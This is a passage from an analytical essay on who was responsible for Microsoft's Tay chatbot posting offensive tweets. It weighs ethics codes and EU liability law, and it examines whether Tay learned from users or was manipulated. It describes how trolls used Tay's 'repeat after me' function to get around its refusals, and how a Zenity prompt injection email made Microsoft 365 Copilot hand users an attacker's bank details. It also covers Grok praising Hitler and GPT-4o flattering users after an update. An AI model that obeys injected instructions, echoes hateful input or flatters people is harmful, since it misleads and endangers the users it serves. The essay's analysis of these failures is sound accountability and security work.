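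Ten seconds may also be too short. A reply of "yes, totally" is harmless or appalling depending on the question, so reviewers would have to read both sides of the exchange. At 20 seconds each, Microsoft would have needed about 34 reviewers at a time. Tired reviewers also miss things, so the authors' claim that the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets is too strong. If one tweet in a hundred was offensive and reviewers missed one in twenty of those, 48 would still have gone out, enough to generate many headlines.

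Microsoft could have avoided much of this by slowing Tay down or letting fewer people use it. Five reviewers can approve 30 tweets a minute, which is enough for a small trial. But they could not have kept up with an audience like XiaoIce's 40 million users, and checking a bot's posts does not stop it from learning the wrong things in the background. The calculation supports close human monitoring as a precaution for the first days, which is all the authors use it for, but not as a permanent way to run a popular chatbot.

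### Photoshop, trolls and shared agency

Alex Champandard, the AI researcher who had defended reply bots in the press, thought blaming their makers would halt progress in creative AI, and tweeted, "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson replied that Champandard had confused a tool for making things with a thing somebody had made. Tay was a single bot that Microsoft made, ran and invited people to talk to. If it had been a kit for building bots, and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, we might condemn those customers while still discussing whether to regulate the kit. Bryson added that taking responsibility for a Twitter bot was already established practice and did not meaningfully limit anyone's creativity.

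Bryson's argument is stronger in this exchange, although the comparison with Photoshop has some merit where a user dictated the exact words. Even then, Adobe doesn't publish Photoshop users' pictures under its own name. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky make a similar distinction in the 2019 paper. They say a company that sells paint and brushes deserves no blame for a racist sign, but might deserve some if one of its spray paints turned out to be especially useful for graffiti and the company did nothing to discourage that use.

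Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky disagree with Bryson about Microsoft's apology. Bryson was happy to support the company because it had accepted responsibility, but the authors think that accepting responsibility afterwards does not make up for taking too little care beforehand.

Scherer, who expected the law to settle such questions, gave reasons for treating designers leniently. The rules of politeness are hard to program because they depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time. Limits that stop a system from learning bad things might also stop it from learning good ones. A warning label would not have deterred the trolls.

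These reasons carry less weight for Tay than they might for other systems, because it is obvious that a chatbot should not praise Hitler. If anything, the fact that warnings are futile counts against leniency, since the developer then has to provide the protection.

Scherer also saw problems with blaming the people who teach a system. It may be impossible to trace where the system learned something, or it may have learned it from thousands of small contributions, none of which deserves punishment. Some people may teach it bad things by accident, or without knowing that it is learning from them. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption. His reasoning shows that developers are the most practical people to hold responsible, but not quite that they are at fault. In Tay's case it comes close to showing fault, because Microsoft was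 also best placed to prevent the harm.

Neff and Nagy question whether anyone can separate the contributions so neatly. They describe "symbiotic agency", in which people act through a technology that in turn shapes what they do. Microsoft meant Tay to be a fun companion, while many users saw it as a toy to break or a mirror of society. The tweets resulted from the interaction between Microsoft's intentions and users' perceptions. Neff and Nagy point out that similar software had behaved differently on Chinese social networks.

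This convincingly describes how the tweets came about, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for them. Several parties can contribute to a harm without being equally responsible for it. Microsoft chose the platform and the persona and invited users to teach the bot, and it could have changed any of these decisions. If users' expectations help determine what a bot does, developers also need to study those expectations before they release it.

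### Later rules

The ACM Code of Ethics, adopted in June 2018, contains the closest match to the authors' demands. Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If developers cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them frequently "as the system evolves in use", or not deploy it. Under Principle 2.9, if misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to build the system.

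Wolf and Miller helped to write this as members of the executive committee of the task force that drafted the Code. Grodzinsky belonged to the ACM's ethics committee, which Wolf co-chaired. The second draft, which Communications of the ACM published in 2017, called for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems", a phrase almost the same as the authors' definition of learning software. The third draft kept this phrase and added "evolves in use" (ACM, 2017). The final version refers instead to "machine learning systems", which also covers systems that stop learning before release.

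None of this shows that the Tay paper influenced the Code. The task force's explanation of the second draft does not mention the paper, and *Making a Positive Impact*, in Communications of the ACM, gives a broader motive, the questions about AI, machine learning and robotics that members had been sending the ethics committee. The same people probably brought the same concerns to the paper and the Code.

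The Code improves on the four imperatives by asking developers to keep checking after release. It is weaker in that it does not require review boards and says only that a reported violation may lead to "remedial action" under a separate ACM policy. The ACM case study also assigns blame more widely than the Tay paper does. It faults Blocker Plus for a design that failed to guard against misuse, and the activists because public access to a system does not authorise people to feed it malicious input.

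The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which is legally binding, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the victim to prove fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. As adopted, the directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to update their laws and covers products placed on the market after that date, so the older rules still apply at the start of December 2026.

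Liability without fault avoids much of Matthias's problem, because a court can order a manufacturer to pay without deciding that it deserves blame. But the directive is less demanding than a strict reading of the authors' maxim. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though not by showing only that it was unaware of the defect. The directive would also have done little about Tay, because it compensates people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, but not for insults.

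## Whether Tay learned its offensive tweets from users

Wolf and colleagues disagree with the rogue-bot story about who was to blame, but they share its assumption that talking to hostile people changed Tay. Neither account shows that this happened. Wolf and colleagues do not mention the "repeat after me" function, through which users dictated many of the worst tweets.

An offensive tweet could have reached Tay's account in at least three ways:

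- A user dictated it through "repeat after me".
- Tay produced it from the public conversations that Microsoft had collected before the release.
- Conversations on the day changed the program, and Tay then posted something that it would not have posted that morning.

Tay was learning software in Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky's sense only if the program changed during the day it was online. A program that stays fixed after release can still repeat what users tell it to say and reproduce anything in its training data.

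### Dictated tweets

Users needed no skill to abuse the function. The flyingpenguin post *Repeat After Me* (2016) describes how a user sent Tay "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would try, the user sent an offensive sentence and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last message, so that it looked like Tay's own opinion. Davi Ottenheimer, the security specialist who wrote the post, compared this to recording your own voice and pointing at the tape recorder when it plays.

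BuzzFeed News reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to provoke Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay declined to comment on such issues, so the user switched to "repeat after me". According to the article, many of the most glaring examples followed this pattern. Microsoft had evidently given Tay some protection in ordinary conversation, but users could get around it by dictating what Tay should say.

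Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, worked out when people found Tay's "repeat after me" function. On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Thomas dates the first 4chan thread about Tay to 11:00 on 23 March. For almost six hours, people on the board baited the bot more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they had corrupted it or knew how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the function by accident, and at 16:55 somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with an example.

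This timing is some evidence against the idea that trolls gradually taught Tay to write hateful tweets. They tried for most of a working day with little success, then found a way to make the bot post anything they liked. The timing doesn't rule out learning, since a bot that updated itself only every few hours might also have seemed unaffected at first.

Nobody has published a count of the dictated tweets. The Verge searched Tay's timeline and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Ottenheimer claimed to have analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones, but published only a small, non-random sample. Screenshots often leave out the message that came before, so they can't be used to establish how many tweets were dictated.

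Tay could also have learned from dictation if it stored the dictated text and reused it. Thomas originally wrote that the phrases had entered Tay's language system and become available for later conversations, but withdrew the claim in an update to the same post after looking for examples and finding none. That search could not prove that Tay never reused dictated text, because Microsoft was deleting offensive tweets and Thomas had to recover at least one thread from Google's cache.

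The function's origin is less clear. Thomas guessed that developers had written it for their own use and forgotten to remove it. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) then linked it to ALICE, a free chatbot that answers from a long list of hand-written rules, some dating from 2001. The match is poor, because ALICE repeated a user's words after "repeat this" but answered with three dots when Thomas typed "repeat after me". Under an older version of the rule, it told the user to stop playing word games. Thomas presented the link as an inference, but Ottenheimer wrongly called it "scientific proof".

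BuzzFeed News described the function as a game, so Microsoft may have built it on purpose for a bot meant to be playful. Under either explanation, it was a fixed rule, not something Tay had learned from the public. Two years later, Metz and Collins's *To give AI the gift of gab, Silicon Valley needs to offend* likewise attributed the episode largely to "a simple design flaw".

### Text from before the release

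Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, argued that Tay was "toxic before human contact". Merity's *TayAndYou* (2016) shows that one of Tay's seemingly witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, so Tay is unlikely to have learned it from its conversations on 23 March. Merity attributed this to overfitting, in which a program memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns from them.

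Merity expected that most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, were near-copies of older tweets. The post doesn't establish this, since it shows only one matching pair, in which Tay's reply was amusing rather than hateful. Merity also had no details of the model and had to guess at its design from similar systems. Merity was suitably cautious about whether Tay learned anything after its release, writing that it was "entirely possible" that it did not.

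An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog supported the same conclusion. The commenter claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft and said the bot was really a search engine, which would mean that it looked up stored replies instead of composing new ones. That would explain the duplicate, but nobody has verified who wrote the comment. Even if the claim is true, Tay could still have learned from users, because a search engine that adds today's tweets to its index can return them tomorrow.

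If Merity was right about the data, Microsoft's statement that it had cleaned and filtered the public conversations becomes harder to defend. Merity suggested removing anything that discussed Hitler, reasoning that no public relations department would let its human staff tweet about him. This crude rule would also delete sensible remarks about history, but a chatbot built to share jokes and horoscopes did not need them.

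### Replies that nobody dictated

The best evidence that Tay learned from users is that it gave some offensive replies that no user had dictated. In the most famous case, a user asked during a dull conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge also found an undictated reply denying that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, was a real woman. A journalist at MIT Technology Review reported asking Tay to choose between Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, and Tay replied by accusing Swift of rape.

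IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had "internalized" language from trolls, but gives no troll's message that resembles it. Thomas thought the reply looked like an ordinary mistake: a program that builds sentences from a large body of text had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attached them to Gervais. Thomas suggested that if someone had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, the same program might have said that he learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity, and nobody would have taken a screenshot.

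A program can produce offensive text without anyone teaching it to. Merity describes a conversational model that Google trained on film and television subtitles. When asked what was immoral, it produced the reply "the fact that you have a child". The model had put this together from pieces of film dialogue, without any influence from trolls, and journalists interpreted it as a philosophy.

Tay also contradicted itself more than one would expect if trolls had converted it. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also said it loved feminism. Another of its tweets about Jenner called her a hero and a beautiful woman. If users had been making Tay steadily more hateful, the friendly answers should have become rarer as the day went on, and The Verge doesn't report such a trend. A bot drawing on a large collection of tweets would produce contradictions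 like these from the start, because Twitter users disagreed about feminism and Jenner long before Tay existed.

A fixed program can reflect its users in other ways. Systems of the type Merity had in mind take the preceding messages as input, so a hostile conversation can produce a hostile reply without changing the program. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and post a message over it. BuzzFeed News showed users using this feature with a picture of Hitler, which made a stock joke offensive.

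Microsoft's staff may also have changed Tay's replies. Thomas reproduced what looked like a hand-written rule against Gamergate, which suggests Sinders was wrong to think the company had prepared nothing on that subject. The Washington Post noticed several nearly identical replies about Gamergate and suspected that employees had started to intervene during the day. If they had, even a clear difference between Tay's morning and evening tweets would not show that the program had learned anything by itself.

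Convincing evidence of learning would connect a particular input to a later reply. An example would be an odd phrase that users invented on 23 March and that Tay later used, unprompted, with a different user. Thomas quotes a programmer who had this kind of evidence about another bot. It turned "casually racist" a day or two after its launch, and the programmer used logs to trace the change to one vitriolic person. Months later the bot had improved but still lapsed occasionally. So learning after release can produce this failure, but nobody outside Microsoft has been able to trace one of Tay's offensive tweets in the same way.

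### What Microsoft has said since

Microsoft's public descriptions of Tay's learning were vague. Snopes quotes the rest of the company's slogan about Tay getting smarter as "so the experience can be more personalized for you". That could simply mean that Tay remembered facts about each user, in which case a troll's insults would not have affected its replies to anyone else. Ottenheimer quotes a spokeswoman as saying that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", which suggests that Microsoft might have collected conversations for later use without updating the live bot. But the company's first statement after the failure said that some replies were inappropriate "as it learns", which most naturally describes a program that changes while in use.

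The closest thing to a later technical account is an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. ATLAS is the successor to a guide for security analysts that Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released in October 2020. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the guide. The ATLAS entry is titled "Tay Poisoning" and lists Microsoft as the reporter and "4chan Users" as the attackers. According to the entry, Tay's conversations could directly influence it. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the steps of the supposed attack: Tay used its conversations as training data, attackers skewed that data through "repeat after me", and Tay then repeated the attackers' language to innocent users.

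This deserves some weight because it appears to be confirmation from the one company that would know, but the entry cites no logs, internal documents or data. An earlier version, preserved in *Case Studies Page*, cites two sources, Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article, and doesn't mention "repeat after me". The current entry's wording also suggests that it draws on the article. IEEE Spectrum said that Tay "internalized" the trolls' language and repeated it "unprompted" to a user who had "innocently asked" about Gervais. The entry refers to Tay's "internalization" of the language, "unpromptedly repeated during interactions with innocent users".

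The catalogue probably took its account of learning from the magazine, whose only example was the Gervais reply. In 2016, Thomas had also made, then withdrawn, the claim that dictation skewed the training data. Somebody at Microsoft may have checked the claim against internal records, but nothing in the entry indicates this.

Microsoft has not disclosed what kind of model Tay used, whether the live program changed on 23 March or, if it did, which messages changed it and how often. It also has not published Tay's logs, explained which filters applied to dictated text or identified the vulnerability that Lee mentioned. Outsiders can say that dictation produced many of the offensive tweets and that at least one reply came from older material, but without this information they cannot tell whether learning after release produced any of them.

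### What happens to the authors' argument

If Tay did not learn after release, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky misdiagnosed its failure. They wrote that Tay and Google Photos were "more than isolated cases of technical programming errors" and revealed a problem in the nature of learning software. But a function that posts whatever a stranger types is a familiar kind of technical programming error. Coca-Cola's automated account had the same weakness, although it did not learn.

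Their general argument about learning software doesn't depend on Tay, so it would be unaffected. But they would lose their main example, and because there are doubts about Google Photos too, they would have no clear case of the failure they describe.

Microsoft is more to blame, however, for tweets produced by "repeat after me" than for tweets Tay learned. A learning bot may behave differently a week after testing, which gives its developers at least a partial excuse, but "repeat after me" would have worked the same way in the laboratory as on Twitter. A tester could have asked Tay to repeat a slur, or a sentence denying the Holocaust, and seen what it posted. Microsoft could therefore have foreseen the details of the failure as well as its general kind. Matthias's responsibility gap does not apply either, because the function was entirely predictable.

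Thomas reached a similar conclusion and blamed poor quality assurance, the ordinary work of finding and removing defects before release. Luntz (2016) put it more harshly in *Microsoft's Chatbot Quickly Converted To Bigotry By The Internet*: "The failure of intelligence was in the makers who couldn't see this coming."

Microsoft could reply that the function was not obvious to everyone who talked to Tay, since hostile strangers on 4chan took almost six hours to learn of it. But Microsoft had the code, while the strangers had to discover the function by accident. Thomas admitted to having no access to that code or to the company's test results, so testers may have found the function and somebody may have decided it was harmless, which would be a different mistake but hardly a more forgivable one.

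Offensive text in the training data is harder to catch than a faulty function. Suppose that Tay would have answered one ordinary message in 10,000 with something vile:

- A team that read 1,000 test replies would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.
- The public, reading 96,000 tweets, would see about ten vile ones.
- To have a 95% chance of finding at least one beforehand, the team would need to read about 30,000 replies.

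The real problem was worse, because trolls ask nastier questions than volunteers do. But Microsoft could have hired people to ask nasty questions, and a fixed program's answers would have been a fair sample of what the public would get. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky's argument for more testing therefore suits a fixed bot better than a learning one. More testing was a sensible precaution, but their reason for it may not have applied to Tay.

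### Learning or public input

In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeated much of what Tay had done. Two months after its posts about South Africa, it praised Hitler on X, formerly Twitter, and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology posted from Grok's account on 12 July 2025, xAI blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. For 16 hours, about as long as Tay lasted, Grok ran on outdated instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and it imitated users' extremist posts.

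By xAI's account, Grok did not learn from users. Their posts were input for its next reply and did not change the model. This explanation is probably incomplete, because a company has reasons to blame a bad update rather than a bad model. Instructions to copy a user's tone can bring out praise of Hitler only if the model can produce it and does not refuse. But if the account is even roughly right, public input can cause a failure like Tay's in software that does not learn after release.

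Input from outsiders can also have lasting effects without retraining a model. MITRE ATLAS describes a test from August 2024 in which researchers at the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches a user's stored emails for answers. They sent an email containing false bank details and instructions to ignore other sources. When the user later asked where to send a payment, Copilot gave the attacker's account. The email changed what Copilot could look up but left the model unchanged. It is unclear whether this counts as software that "changes its program", but the user could end up paying the attacker either way.

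OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, was almost the reverse of Grok's, because the public did influence the model's training and nobody was attacking it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models partly by rewarding them for good answers. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

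This supports part of what Wolf and colleagues feared. Software that learns from the public can go wrong even when everyone uses it in good faith, and filtering slurs or banning trolls would not have prevented that. But their contrast between fixed software and software that changes during use leaves out the common case of software retrained on user feedback between releases. OpenAI collected the ratings, trained a new version and could test it before release.

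OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and so did trials with a small number of users, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.
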